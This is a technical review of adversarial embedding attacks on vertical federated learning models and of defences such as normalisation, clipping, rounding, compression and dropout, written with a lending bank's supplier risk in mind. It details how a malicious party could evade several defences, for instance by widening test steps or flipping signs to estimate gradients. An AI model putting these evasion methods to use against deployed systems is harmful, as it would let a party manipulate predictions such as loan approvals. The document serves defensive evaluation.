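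The first step must take into account how common each answer is. On the credit data, where one party held 13 of the 23 features, an average unaltered input from that party fixed the answer for 82.40 per cent of the other party's inputs, against 39 to 48 per cent on the other datasets. But 25,000 of the 30,000 customers belong to one class, so a model that nearly always gives the common answer would produce a figure of about 83 per cent even without domination. Pang and colleagues suggest checking such cases by measuring how sensitive the output is to the other party's input.

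If encryption hides the embeddings, the parties have to cooperate. Pang and colleagues designed a search for this case based on fuzz testing, which looks for software faults by feeding a program many altered inputs. Each party reports a single number for how strongly its input affects the output, and the search keeps the alterations that reduce the other party's number. Starting from 1,000 ordinary inputs, the search found 113 dominating inputs on MNIST and 773 on CIFAR-10 in 12 hours with two parties. The reported numbers could in theory leak something about a party's data, though Pang and colleagues consider the risk low.

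### More parties and more attackers

Qiu and colleagues found that attacks on both the bankruptcy data and CIFAR-10 became more successful as honest parties joined, with the attacker's share of the features fixed at 10 per cent. With two parties, the label holder had the other 90 per cent. Each additional party then took 10 per cent from the label holder, until ten parties had 10 per cent each.

Qiu and colleagues suspect that a party with 90 per cent of the features dominates the prediction, while having ten equal parties makes it easier for one of them to control it. The linear model can't reproduce this effect, because the honest parties' joint support stays the same however many of them supply it, so the difference must arise in training. A bottom model with a tenth of a picture may extract weaker evidence than one with nine tenths, which would lower the honest parties' joint margin.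 Whatever the cause, a bank that divides its data collection among more suppliers should test the existing ones again, even if their own shares haven't changed.

Pang and colleagues found the opposite trend, but in their experiment the attacker's share shrank as parties joined. On MNIST, the attacker held 14 of the 28 columns with two parties, 11 with three and 8 with five. Its success rate fell from 92.9 to 56.0 and then 48.0 per cent when it could alter its input at will, and from 34.5 to 9.4 and then 3.2 per cent with bounded changes. On CIFAR-10, the rate with bounded changes fell from 98.9 to 51.2 and then 49.3 per cent. The two-party figures are for an attacker with true gradients, so a black-box attacker would probably do somewhat worse. Together, the two experiments suggest that extra parties help only if they reduce the attacker's share.

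Several attackers together hold a larger share of the features than one, and the ASR of Yao and colleagues' intruder rose when it could alter more channels at once. They also measured the average number of queries it needed to succeed on half of the samples. The tests used the credit data and Real-sim (20,958 features), with seven parties and between one and seven channels under attack. The intruder needed fewer queries when it attacked more channels, and fewer on the simpler credit data than on Real-sim. Dividing Real-sim among ten parties instead of seven raised the number of queries for the same number of channels, because each party then held fewer features. Adding layers to the top model gave no protection, and the intruder even needed fewer queries against a deeper model.

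These tests allowed the attacker to change each number by up to 80 per cent of the embedding's range, whereas most of Yao and colleagues' experiments used 30 per cent or less. The tests show how exposure changes with the number of channels, but an attacker would probably need more queries or more channels if the server enforced a tighter limit.

Attackers don't have to cooperate to control the results. Pang and colleagues had two malicious parties use dominating inputs at the same time, each prepared independently. With one honest party present, one of the two attackers determined 98.67 per cent of the results on MNIST and 96.45 per cent on CIFAR-10. With three honest parties, the figures were 93.48 and 90.38 per cent.

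### Certificates for a limited number of altered features

Tests cover only the attacks that were tried, whereas a certificate proves that no attack can change a particular prediction by altering up to a stated number of features. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) obtains such proofs by hiding most of the input. Its method classifies the same image many times, each time with a new random selection of $k$ of its $d$ pixels visible and the rest blanked out. The class chosen most often becomes the prediction.

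The proof is a matter of counting. If the attacker alters $\rho$ pixels, a vote can change only when the random selection includes at least one of them. The probability of that is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}$$

so no class can gain or lose more than a fraction $\Delta$ of the votes. If the winning class has a fraction $p$ and $p - \Delta$ is above one half, it wins whatever the attacker does. The classifier estimates $p$ from a random sample of selections, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability.

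On MNIST, with 45 of the 784 pixels visible, altering eight pixels gives $\Delta = 0.38$. A class with more than 88 per cent of the votes is therefore safe against any change to eight pixels. At this setting, Levine and Feizi's classifier was about 97 per cent accurate and its median certificate was eight pixels, so at least half of the test pictures had a guarantee for eight or more. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the median was 16 pixels. The guarantee is a minimum, and actual attacks on MNIST had to change a median of 31 pixels.

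Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, permanently assign each feature to exactly one of $T$ small models, which then vote on the prediction. An altered feature can change at most one vote, and a changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two. The prediction is therefore safe against changes to any $\lfloor g/2 \rfloor$ features, where $g$ is the winner's lead, minus one if a tie would go to the rival. For example, if 21 models vote 15 to 6, the lead is nine and the prediction is safe against changes to any four features.

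This guarantee holds with certainty, even if the attacker poisons its chosen features in every training sample and also alters them at prediction time. Each prediction takes one pass through each small model, fewer than 200 passes in all, whereas randomised ablation can take 100,000.

The table compares the two methods by their median number of certified features, with accuracy in brackets. The ablation figures use a tighter analysis by Jia and colleagues, which raised the median certificate on CIFAR-10 from 7 to 10 pixels. A temperature prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true value, and a house price prediction if it is within 15 per cent.

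| Dataset | Features | Randomised ablation | Partitioning at the same certificate | Partitioning at its largest certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 10 (64.7%) | 10 (75.0%) | 13 (62.4%) |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 (93.1%) | 10 (96.1%) | 12 (87.2%) |
| Temperatures | 128 | 1 (75.2%) | 1 (85.3%) | 4 (76.1%) |
| House prices | 352 | 1 (67.2%) | 1 (84.6%) | 3 (65.5%) |

Partitioning was more accurate at every matching certificate size, but accuracy fell sharply with larger certificates. On the house-price data, certifying three features instead of one lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the largest certificates rely on a run-off between the two leading classes, which can't help a two-class model.

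### Do certificates fit a party's block of features?

The largest certificates in the table cover between 0.9 and 3.1 per cent of the features, but a party in VFL usually holds far more. Randomised ablation can't give useful certificates for shares that large. Certifying 10 per cent of MNIST's pixels requires $\Delta$ to stay below one half with 78 altered pixels, so at most six pixels can be visible. Levine and Feizi's classifier was only about 32 per cent accurate with five visible pixels. No setting can certify half of the pixels, because even a single visible pixel has a 50 per cent chance of being one that the attacker altered.

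Hiding individual numbers in the embeddings instead of the original features would not help when there are two parties. In Qiu and colleagues' set-up, each party sends the server 16 numbers regardless of how many features it holds, so a company with 10 per cent of the features controls half of the numbers.

Patch defences, which protect against tampering in a small connected area of a picture, seem closer to VFL, since a party often holds a connected strip. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared several on CIFAR-10 with 24 altered pixels. Partitioning certified 41.6 per cent of predictions whatever the shape of the patch. One specialised method certified between 0 and 72.7 per cent depending on the shape, and another between 43.1 and 60.2 per cent. But 24 pixels are 2.3 per cent of the picture, while each of the eight parties in Yao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment held 12.5 per cent.

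Partitioning the features among models can protect against an attacker who holds a block of them if the division follows the parties. Hammoudeh and Lowd had vertically divided data in mind, but their example is a sensor network with one feature per sensor, and for tabular data they assign features to models at random. A party with 13 of the 128 weather features would then have features in about ten of the 21 models, far more than the four that the median certificate covers. If each party's features were kept together, those 13 would fit into three models, and a certificate for four would cover the whole party.

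A party that controls a fraction $s$ of the models can shift the lead by $2s$ of all votes. Against a party with 10 per cent of the models, the winner needs a lead of 20 percentage points, such as 60 to 40. Against 30 per cent it needs 80 to 20, and against 50 per cent it needs every vote. The drawback is that no model can combine features from different parties. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that any partition loses such combinations. In VFL, these combinations may be the reason for collaborating. The accuracies in the table come from other partitions, so a bank would have to measure this loss on its own data.

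With only two parties and one model each, the certificate depends entirely on how the server breaks ties. If a tie means "reject", the company can't turn a rejection by both models into an approval, because changing its own vote only produces a tie. This rule would stop the sale of loan approvals, but the bank would never approve anyone its own model rejects, and the company could block any applicant.

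## Normalising embeddings and other input transformations

The server can keep the joint top model and alter each embedding before the top model uses it, which is a milder change than giving each party a separate model. It can do this without suspecting any particular party. Qiu and colleagues chose this approach after ruling out detectors, which need clean samples, and adversarial training (training on attacked samples), which needs the attacker's cooperation and too much computing for a business. They tested normalisation as the transformation.

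### What layer normalisation removes

Layer normalisation shifts and rescales an embedding so that its numbers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. For an embedding $v$ of $d$ numbers, the result is

$$y_i = \frac{v_i - m}{\sqrt{q^2 + \eta}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j v_j, \qquad q^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j (v_j - m)^2$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many implementations then apply a learned weight and offset to each number, which doesn't affect the argument here.

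The embedding (4, 0, 0, 0) has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3} = 1.73$, so normalising it gives (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). The embedding (40, 0, 0, 0) has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 17.3, and normalising it gives the same result, so an attacker gains nothing by multiplying its embedding by ten.

The derivative shows what else disappears. Leaving out $\eta$, and writing $[i=j]$ for 1 when the two indices match and 0 otherwise,

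$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial v_j} = \frac{1}{q}\left([i=j] - \frac{1}{d} - \frac{y_i\,y_j}{d}\right)$$

Adding the same amount to every number in the embedding has no effect, because the normalised values $y_i$ sum to zero. Stretching the embedding around its mean has no effect either, because the squares of the $y_i$ sum to $d$. Every other change still affects the normalised embedding, so an attacker with an embedding of 16 numbers can use 14 of the original 16 independent directions. The normalised embedding always has a length of $\sqrt{16} = 4$, so the attacker can no longer increase the length of its contribution, but it can still choose the direction.

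Very short embeddings are an exception. In the invented loan model, where each party sends two numbers, layer normalisation would reduce each pair to (1, −1) or (−1, 1), depending on which number was larger.

### The response to a small test step

Suppose the attacker holds the embedding (4, 0, 0, 0) and tests each number with a step of 0.01. Raising the first number changes nothing, since (4.01, 0, 0, 0) is a scaled version of the same embedding. Raising the second number increases its normalised value by 0.0038 and decreases the third and fourth values by 0.0019 each. At (40, 0, 0, 0), the same step has a tenth of the effect, because the derivative contains $1/q$. But the attacker can restore the stronger response by dividing its whole embedding by ten, which doesn't change the prediction.

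For 16 numbers with a standard deviation of 1, a step of 0.01 moves the tested number by 0.00875 on average, so the response is only slightly weaker than without normalisation. The response is also smooth, so the symmetric difference still gives a good estimate of the slope the attacker needs, which is that of the whole system, including normalisation.

The estimate does break down near an embedding of zeros, where the generation attack starts without poisoning. With $\eta = 10^{-5}$, testing one number at +0.01 and −0.01 produces two normalised embeddings of length 2.4 that point in opposite directions. The attacker learns which of these distant embeddings works better, but not the local slope. As the embedding grows, the test steps become small again relative to its spread. An attacker who knew about the normalisation could also start elsewhere.

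### What Qiu and colleagues found

Qiu and colleagues normalised every party's embedding and varied the attacker's share of the features from 10 to 90 per cent on six datasets. They let the attacker see posteriors and poison the model first, so its search started from the planted vector rather than from zeros. The results therefore show how well normalisation protects a poisoned model, not one that every party trained honestly.

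The experiment exists in two versions with different numbers. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models with Adversarial Embedding* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested three datasets and reported the result for the best of ten adversarial embeddings. The revised version, published in a journal in 2024, reports the average of ten. The 2022 attack also adds momentum to the search, which the 2024 attack does not. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the generation attack in both versions.

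| Version | Dataset | Feature ratio | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Bankruptcy | 10% | over 90% | 50% |
| 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 30% | 92% | 53% |
| 2024 | Bankruptcy | 10% | over 99% | 30% |
| 2024 | MNIST | 30% | 85% | 0% |

In both versions, the attacks kept their strength when the attacker held more than half of the features. The 2022 version reports no protection on the film reviews, while the 2024 version reports a clear effect on every dataset. The bankruptcy results matter most for a bank. There, an attacker supplying a tenth of the features still succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and the 2022 version calls the higher figure a severe threat to real business.

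Neither version reports main-task accuracy under normalisation. Both abstracts state that the defences usually reduce performance on the VFL task, but the losses the papers describe come from dropout.

Normalisation is likely to reduce accuracy somewhat, because an honest bottom model may use a long embedding for strong evidence and a short one for weak evidence, and normalisation makes the two equally long. It also enlarges the embedding of a party that has almost no useful information about a customer. A model trained with normalisation from the start could learn to encode the strength of evidence in the embedding's direction instead, so the loss of accuracy might be small. Adding normalisation to a finished model would probably reduce accuracy more.

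### Hidden gradients or limited influence?

Qiu and colleagues say normalisation protects against the attack because it transforms the altered embedding, so the attacker cannot approximate the gradients. Ye and colleagues repeat this explanation in their survey without testing it themselves. An alternative explanation is that the attacker can still find a good direction but can no longer move the embedding far enough along it.

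The derivative is evidence against the first explanation, because a symmetric difference still works with a smooth transformation. The results for the replay attack and the scale attack, which sends an enlarged embedding, are also evidence against it. Neither attack estimates a gradient, yet on MNIST at a feature ratio of 30 per cent, their success fell much as the generation attack's did. Normalisation cancels the scale attack's enlargement by design. The fall in the replay attack's success suggests that the top model had come to depend less on the attacker's embedding, or on the planted vector.

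The results for attackers with more than 50 per cent of the features also fit the explanation that normalisation limits an attacker's influence. Attackers with 10 and 70 per cent of the features both send 16 numbers through the same normalisation, so if it hid the slopes, it should hide them from both. But a limit on influence should fail against a party with enough weight, as it did in the linear illustration. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a dominant party may succeed with a poor gradient estimate or with none.

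Qiu and colleagues tried normalisation to limit the size of activations, the numbers passed between layers, but they doubt that it would stop attackers. They suggest that an attacker could get round it by preparing the embedding on a different model or finding it by heuristic search, and leave both methods to future work. The 2022 version adds that a substitute model is hard to train without the other parties' embeddings. Either method would defeat a defence that only hid gradients, but would achieve less against one that limited the embedding's influence, because even the best embedding might be too weak.

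One experiment would largely settle whether normalisation works by limiting the attacker's influence or by spoiling the attacker's gradient estimates. The server trains a model with normalisation and attacks it twice, once with estimated gradients and once with true gradients calculated through the normalisation. Both attacks start from the same point and run for the same number of steps. If both fail, the attacker's influence is too small. If only the attack with estimated gradients fails, normalisation has spoiled the estimates. The server could also measure the angle between the two gradients directly. Pang and colleagues compared true and estimated gradients on undefended models, which shows that such a test is practical.

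The answer matters to a buyer because protection that depends on the attacker's estimates being bad could vanish when the attacker changes its step size or starting point. If the protection comes from the attacker's limited influence instead, it should last longer, at least until the attacker's share of the features grows.

### A limit on size, tested without queries

*HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) tested a limit on influence against an attacker that sends no queries, so its result helps separate the two explanations. The attacker first trains its bottom model on its own unlabelled data. It then uses one known sample of the target class to identify others, and optimises an adversarial embedding with the gradients that the server returns during training.

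The LIMIT defence acts after training, when the attacker has already finished its embedding, so it can't have interfered with the optimisation. It restricts the attacker's embedding to the length of the active party's embedding, and the top-model weights for the attacker to the size of those for the active party. The table shows the results with two parties. The undefended figures are ranges over three starting times for the attack.

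| Dataset | ASR, undefended (%) | ASR, LIMIT (%) | Accuracy, undefended (%) | Accuracy, LIMIT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.2–99.8 | 73.5 | 83.2–83.4 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5–86.3 | 50.6 | 51.3–52.1 | 49.5 |
| ImageNette (photographs) | 99.3–100 | 91.7 | 78.6–79.2 | 74.6 |
| NUS-WIDE | about 100 | 98.7 | 66.3–66.4 | 65.2 |
| Income (census records) | 100 | 50.2 | 65.4–66.0 | 62.7 |

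Limiting influence (LIMIT) halved the attack success rate on the income data without hiding any gradients, but had almost no effect on NUS-WIDE. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on NUS-WIDE and by more than 4 on ImageNette. He and Chang call the loss mild and suggest that the tasks may depend more on the attacker's features than on the active party's. They recommend LIMIT as one of three suitable defences, partly because it needs very little computation.

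These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker prepared its embedding without knowing about the limit. An adaptive attacker would search for the best embedding of the permitted length. LIMIT changes both the embedding and the weights, so the results don't show how much each change contributes. Using it also requires deciding which party to restrict, and a bank would presumably apply the limit to every supplier.

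### Clipping

Clipping limits each number separately, so it doesn't affect an attacker whose test values stay within the allowed range. If the server clips to the range from −1 to 1, an attacker who estimates the slope at 0.5 by testing a slightly higher and a slightly lower value gets the same answers as without clipping. At 1.5, both test values become 1, so the estimated slope is zero. At 1, the higher test value is clipped back to 1 and only the lower one has any effect, so the estimate is half the true slope.

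The server can instead clip the length of the whole embedding, shrinking it only if it exceeds a limit $C$. For embeddings longer than $C$, a test step has a similar effect to one under layer normalisation, because the server's output still depends on the embedding's direction but stretching it has no effect. Shorter embeddings pass through unaltered, so an honest party can still signal weak evidence. A length limit should therefore reduce accuracy less than full normalisation, but He and Chang's figures are for a limit combined with weight control, and Qiu and colleagues report no accuracy for normalisation to compare them with.

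Yao and colleagues' intruder succeeds on many samples despite a limit on the size of its changes. Tan and colleagues similarly restricted their own attacker by reducing the maximum distance it could move an embedding. On CIFAR-10, the restriction made little difference. On a tabular version of Fashion-MNIST, cutting the permitted distance to a tenth lowered the attack success rate from about 90 to 66.82 per cent. Their attacker uses a substitute model instead of estimating gradients from queries, but the result shows that harmful embeddings can lie so close to honest ones that no reasonable size limit would exclude them.

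The server can also restrict how many numbers a party sends. In one of He and Chang's tests on images, the attacker's share of the joined embedding matched its share of the features, and the attack performed poorly on all three image datasets when that share was below 30 per cent. On ImageNette the ASR fell below 50 per cent, whereas it had stayed above 88 per cent when four parties sent equally long embeddings and the attacker supplied a quarter of the numbers. He and Chang infer that the top model relies mainly on the party that supplies most of the embedding. A bank could easily adopt this rule, giving a supplier with a tenth of the features a tenth of the numbers rather than half, as in Qiu and colleagues' set-up. Making every party's embedding smaller is less promising, because it lowered accuracy and hardly weakened the attack except at an extremely small size on CIFAR-10.

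### Rounding, binarising and compressing embeddings

Rounding disrupts small test steps far more than layer normalisation does. Suppose an attacker's numbers lie between −2 and 2, and the server rounds them to levels 0.08 apart, which makes 50 bins. If the attacker tests two values 0.02 apart, they round to the same level three times out of four, which makes the estimated slope zero. Otherwise they round to neighbouring levels, and the estimate is four times too large. With five bins, the levels are 0.8 apart, and the attacker sees a difference in only one test in 40, magnified 40 times.

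The attacker can easily get around the binning by choosing two test values one bin apart, which always land on neighbouring levels. With five bins, it would use a step of 0.4 instead of 0.01. It then learns the average slope across a bin, which is enough because the server accepts nothing finer.

Tan and colleagues tested rounding in 2025, with bins that covered the range of the attacker's embeddings during training. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 92.45 per cent with 50 bins and 91.56 per cent with five. Their attacker plans its embedding on the substitute model, so the test doesn't measure how rounding affects estimates from queries. It does show that harmful embeddings usually still work when rounded to five bins. A defence that leaves the ASR above 90 per cent isn't worth any loss of accuracy.

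Binarising goes further and keeps only the sign of each number, so a small test step has no effect unless the number is close to zero. But the attacker no longer needs to estimate slopes. It can send one embedding, then flip each of the 16 signs in turn to see which flips help. This takes 17 queries, compared with 32 for a full set of symmetric differences. Because the signs can interact, the attacker may need several rounds, but even ten would take only 170 queries. Binarising also limits each honest party to 16 bits of information per customer. Qiu and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and He and Chang did not test binarised embeddings, so the case against them rests on this arithmetic.

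Compression gave better results in Tan and colleagues' tests. The server keeps only the numbers with the largest absolute values in the attacker's embedding and sets the rest to zero. If the attacker makes a test change to a number that the server had set to zero, the output does not change unless the number becomes large enough to be kept. Test changes to the retained numbers affect the output as much as they would without compression.

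| Dataset | Share kept | ASR (%) | Main-task accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, tabular | 90% | 89.15 | 90.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, tabular | 10% | 47.50 | 87.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 90.07 | 92.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 7.19 | 78.16 |

The attack no longer worked on CIFAR-10, since its ASR of 7.19 per cent was below the roughly 9 per cent of samples that the model assigned to the target class without any attack. However, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. On the tabular data, accuracy fell by only 3 points, but the attack still succeeded nearly half the time. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on the few numbers that survive compression, and could use queries to find out which ones matter. Tan and colleagues conclude that no defence has yet been found that both removes the threat and preserves accuracy.

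### Transformations borrowed from image classifiers

Rounding embeddings comes from older defences for image classifiers. Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel with fewer levels, such as eight instead of 256. JPEG compression rounds the strengths of the wave patterns that make up each small block of the picture. Smoothing replaces each pixel with the average or median of its neighbourhood.

Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression both turn a smooth response into steps, so a small change to a pixel usually has no effect but occasionally causes a jump. Averaging spreads a change over the neighbouring pixels and weakens it in each, but the response stays smooth, so a finite difference still measures its slope correctly. A median filter ignores most changes to a single pixel, but not a change to the whole neighbourhood. All of these methods reduce accuracy because they also remove detail that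 the classifier could have used.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) reported in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* that transforming inputs stopped many attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then broke these defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their attack ran the transformation normally to get the model's answer, but treated it as if it changed nothing when calculating the gradient. This reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to zero. Their attacker had full access to the model, but an attacker limited to queries can get a similar result by taking wider steps, as with rounded embeddings.

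These defences have a more basic problem in VFL because the server never receives the image. The transformation would have to run on the attacker's computer, before the attacker's bottom model, and a malicious party can skip both and write its embedding directly. Smoothing the embedding on the server also makes little sense, because neighbouring numbers in a 16-number embedding need not be related, unlike neighbouring pixels, which usually show parts of the same object.

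Adding layers to the bottom models is no substitute for normalising embeddings. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026), a study of backdoor attacks on VFL, found that the attack grew steadily stronger as the number of added fully connected layers rose from zero to three, because the embeddings represented the labels better. An attacker can add such layers to its own bottom model without the other parties' agreement.

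## Dropout in the top model

The other defence that Qiu and colleagues tested was dropout, which is applied inside the top model instead of to the embeddings. They chose it because the poisoning phase of their attack depends on the top model memorising a planted vector, and dropout makes a network memorise less.

### Two defences with the same name

Dropout sets the output of each unit in a neural network to zero with probability $r$, the dropout rate, and divides the remaining outputs by $1-r$ so that the total stays the same on average. At a rate of 0.5, it sets about half of the outputs to zero and doubles the rest.

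Developers normally use dropout only during training. Every training sample passes through a different random part of the network, which discourages predictions that depend on a few units working together. After training, the server switches dropout off, so the same embeddings always produce the same posterior. Dropout then adds no noise to the attacker's gradient estimates, so using it during training can defend the top model only by changing what the model learns.

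If the server leaves dropout on at prediction time, each answer comes from a different random part of the top model. Two identical queries then get different posteriors, so the attacker can't tell how much of the difference between two answers comes from the change it made to its query. A bank that buys a system "with dropout" can send the same query twice to check whether dropout stays on after training.

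### What Qiu and colleagues tested

Qiu and colleagues added one dropout layer to the top model, after the activation function of a 64-unit hidden layer, and varied the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.9. The attacker held 30 per cent of the features, saw the model's posteriors and had poisoned the training.

The paper does not state whether dropout stayed on at prediction time, but two details suggest that it did not. The paper describes both defences as strategies for the training process, and it justifies dropout by its effect on what the top model memorises, without mentioning randomness in the model's answers. PyTorch, the library used for the experiments, also switches dropout off when a developer puts a model into evaluation mode.

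On the bankruptcy and click data, dropout had little effect on any attack, though the replay and scale attacks became more successful at a dropout rate of 0.9. Results on the film reviews were similar but fluctuated more. On the three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the facial expressions), dropout made the generation attack almost fail but didn't change the success of the other two.

When Qiu and colleagues looked into why dropout seemed to succeed in the image results, they found that main-task accuracy fell rapidly as the dropout rate rose. They give no accuracy figures, but call the loss unacceptable because it defeats the purpose of collaborating.

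Their explanation is that the top model had begun to behave like a random guess, so the attacker's embedding lost its effect, as did the other parties' embeddings. A model that picks one of ten classes at random assigns the attacker's class to 10 per cent of the attacked samples, whatever the attacker sends, but it also classifies only 10 per cent of ordinary samples correctly. Similarly, a lender that rejected every applicant, including creditworthy ones, would reduce the ASR for selling loan approvals to zero. An ASR therefore means little without the main-task accuracy at the same dropout rate.

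Random guessing doesn't explain all of the image results, though. On MNIST, the replay and scale attacks had worked well enough at this feature ratio for normalisation to weaken them a lot, and a model that guessed at random should have weakened them too. Dropout at prediction time would fit this pattern better, because noisy answers spoil gradient estimates, which the replay and scale attacks don't use. But dropout at prediction time would contradict the hints in the paper. The accuracy at each dropout rate would help to settle this. Without it, the experiment is weak evidence for either kind of dropout.

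### Does dropout weaken the honest party?

Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the simpler attacks improved at a dropout rate of 0.9 because dropout makes the other party's features less available, which raises the attacker's relative importance.

Dropout can't single out the bank's features, because the dropout layer comes after the hidden units have already mixed the two embeddings. Dropping a unit removes both parties' contributions, so their average shares stay the same. But dropout disrupts some signals more than others. Suppose the bank's evidence adds 1 to each of 40 hidden units and subtracts 1 from each of the other 24. With all units active, the total is +16 and the prediction is correct. At a dropout rate of 0.9, only about six units remain, and their total is zero or negative about a third of the time. An attacker who subtracts 3 from every unit makes all 64 negative, so the total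 is negative whichever units remain.

Training with dropout favours signals that the network can repeat across many units. The planted vector, a simple and constant signal, should be easy to repeat, whereas the bank's evidence may depend on subtler combinations. The conjecture is therefore plausible, at least for high dropout rates, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test it. A server could test it by repeating Pang and colleagues' count of dominating inputs at several dropout rates.

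In a 2026 benchmark, Zhao and colleagues tested a related defence, dropout on the embeddings. They averaged the results over nine attacks, most of which plant a backdoor during training.

| Dataset | ASR, undefended (%) | ASR, embedding dropout (%) | Accuracy, undefended (%) | Accuracy, embedding dropout (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite | 37.33 | 35.75 | 63.73 | 68.09 |
| KUHAR | 20.48 | 17.17 | 62.81 | 26.96 |
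| PTB-XL | 49.48 | 44.84 | 41.86 | 46.96 |
| Vehicle | 73.68 | 75.41 | 83.70 | 84.57 |
| NUS-WIDE | 82.80 | 78.42 | 78.08 | 78.65 |

Embedding dropout never lowered the ASR by as much as 5 percentage points, and it slightly raised the ASR on the vehicle data. Its effect on accuracy varied far more. Accuracy improved by up to 5 points on four datasets, as dropout is meant to do for a model that overfits. On KUHAR, accuracy fell by 36 points, and the share of attacked samples that the model still classified correctly fell from 27.20 to 17.92 per cent. A bank therefore can't rely on somebody else's experiment to predict how dropout will affect its own model's accuracy.

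### How much noise dropout adds to an answer

When dropout stays on at prediction time, the amount of noise depends on the rate and on how the prediction is spread over the units. If unit $i$ contributes $u_i$ to the score, the variance of the score is

$$s^2 = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i u_i^2$$

Suppose a top model has 64 hidden units that each contribute 1/64 to a total score of 1. With dropout at a rate of 0.3, which Yao and colleagues tested against their intruder, the score has a variance of $(0.3/0.7)/64 = 0.0067$ and a standard deviation of about 0.08. Equal contributions produce the least noise, and the noise is greater if the same total comes from a few large units or from positive and negative contributions that partly cancel.

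Now suppose that the attacker's test step changes the score by 0.01. The difference between two answers has a variance of $2s^2 = 0.0134$, or a standard deviation of 0.116, which is more than ten times the change the attacker wants to measure. One pair of queries gives the right direction only 53 per cent of the time. Averaging $n$ pairs divides the variance by $n$, so the noise falls to the size of the signal when

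$$n = \frac{2s^2}{0.01^2} \approx 134$$

The attacker then gets the direction right about 84 per cent of the time. This takes 4,288 queries per gradient for an embedding of 16 numbers, compared with 32 when the answers are repeatable. Qiu and colleagues' default budget for the whole attack is 600 queries.

| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of one answer | Pairs needed if the step changes the score by 0.01 | Pairs needed if it changes the score by 0.1 |
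| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 134 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.375 | 2,813 | 29 |

Raising the dropout rate from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies the number of query pairs an attacker needs by 21. But the last column shows how much of this protection an attacker can remove by taking a step ten times as large, if the score changes in proportion to the step. The calculation also assumes that the server makes a new random selection for every answer. If it used the same selection for both queries in a pair, most of the noise would cancel.

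Dropout adds the same noise to honest customers' scores. Suppose a bank approves scores above 0.9 and an applicant would score 1 without dropout. The model in this illustration would reject that applicant about 12 per cent of the time at a dropout rate of 0.3 and about 37 per cent at 0.9. Someone who applied twice with the same records could get different decisions, which a lender would find hard to justify.

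The server could restore accuracy by running the top model many times for each query and returning the average, but this would average out the same noise that protects the model. With 100 runs per answer at a dropout rate of 0.3, the attacker would need to average over only two pairs of queries instead of 134.

### Random dropout in image classifiers

Most of the evidence on prediction-time dropout comes from image classifiers, where the attacker controls the whole image and usually knows the model. In *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) varied the dropout rates for training and prediction separately, which shows the effect of each. They used three attacks. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, JSMA changes the most influential pixels one after another, and C&W searches at length for the smallest change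 that works. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Attack and dataset | No dropout | Training only | Training and prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 32.48 | 15.87 | 13.89 |
| FGSM, MNIST | 40.67 | 22.74 | 16.44 |
| JSMA, MNIST | 91.89 | 90.67 | 26.78 |
| C&W, MNIST | 100 | 100 | 13.89 |

Training with dropout roughly halved the success of the one-step attack but did almost nothing against the two stronger ones, which were weakened only when the model's answers were randomised. Randomising them lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on MNIST and by about 3 points on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 77 per cent and the C&W attack still succeeded 43.33 per cent of the time. Training with dropout offset part of this loss, since a dropout rate of 0.7 in training had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.5 per cent.

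A year later, much the same team got a far less favourable result. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked CIFAR-10 models with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps within a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. The unprotected model had an accuracy of 79.17 per cent, and 29.18 per cent of the attacks on it failed, averaged over several limits. A dropout rate of 0.3 raised the failure rate to 29.63 per cent and lowered accuracy to 78.65 per cent. A rate of 0.7 raised the failure rate by 3.4 points, to 32.62 per cent, and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, to 76.02 per cent. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, every attack on the dropout models succeeded.

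The type of attack probably explains much of the difference. The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that works, so its images end up barely past the decision boundary, and a little randomness can push them back. Projected gradient descent uses all the change it is allowed. A malicious party in VFL is more like an attacker using projected gradient descent, because its embedding doesn't have to look normal to a person, and it can keep changing the embedding until it is well past the boundary.

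Wang and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. One averages the gradient over ten random draws at each step (expectation over transformation). The other switches dropout off in the attacker's copy of the model. Both worked about equally well, and the second needs no averaging. A VFL attacker can't switch off dropout on the server, but an attacker that trains a substitute model, like Qiu and colleagues' attacker without posteriors, has a copy with no randomness from the start.

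### Random pruning of activations

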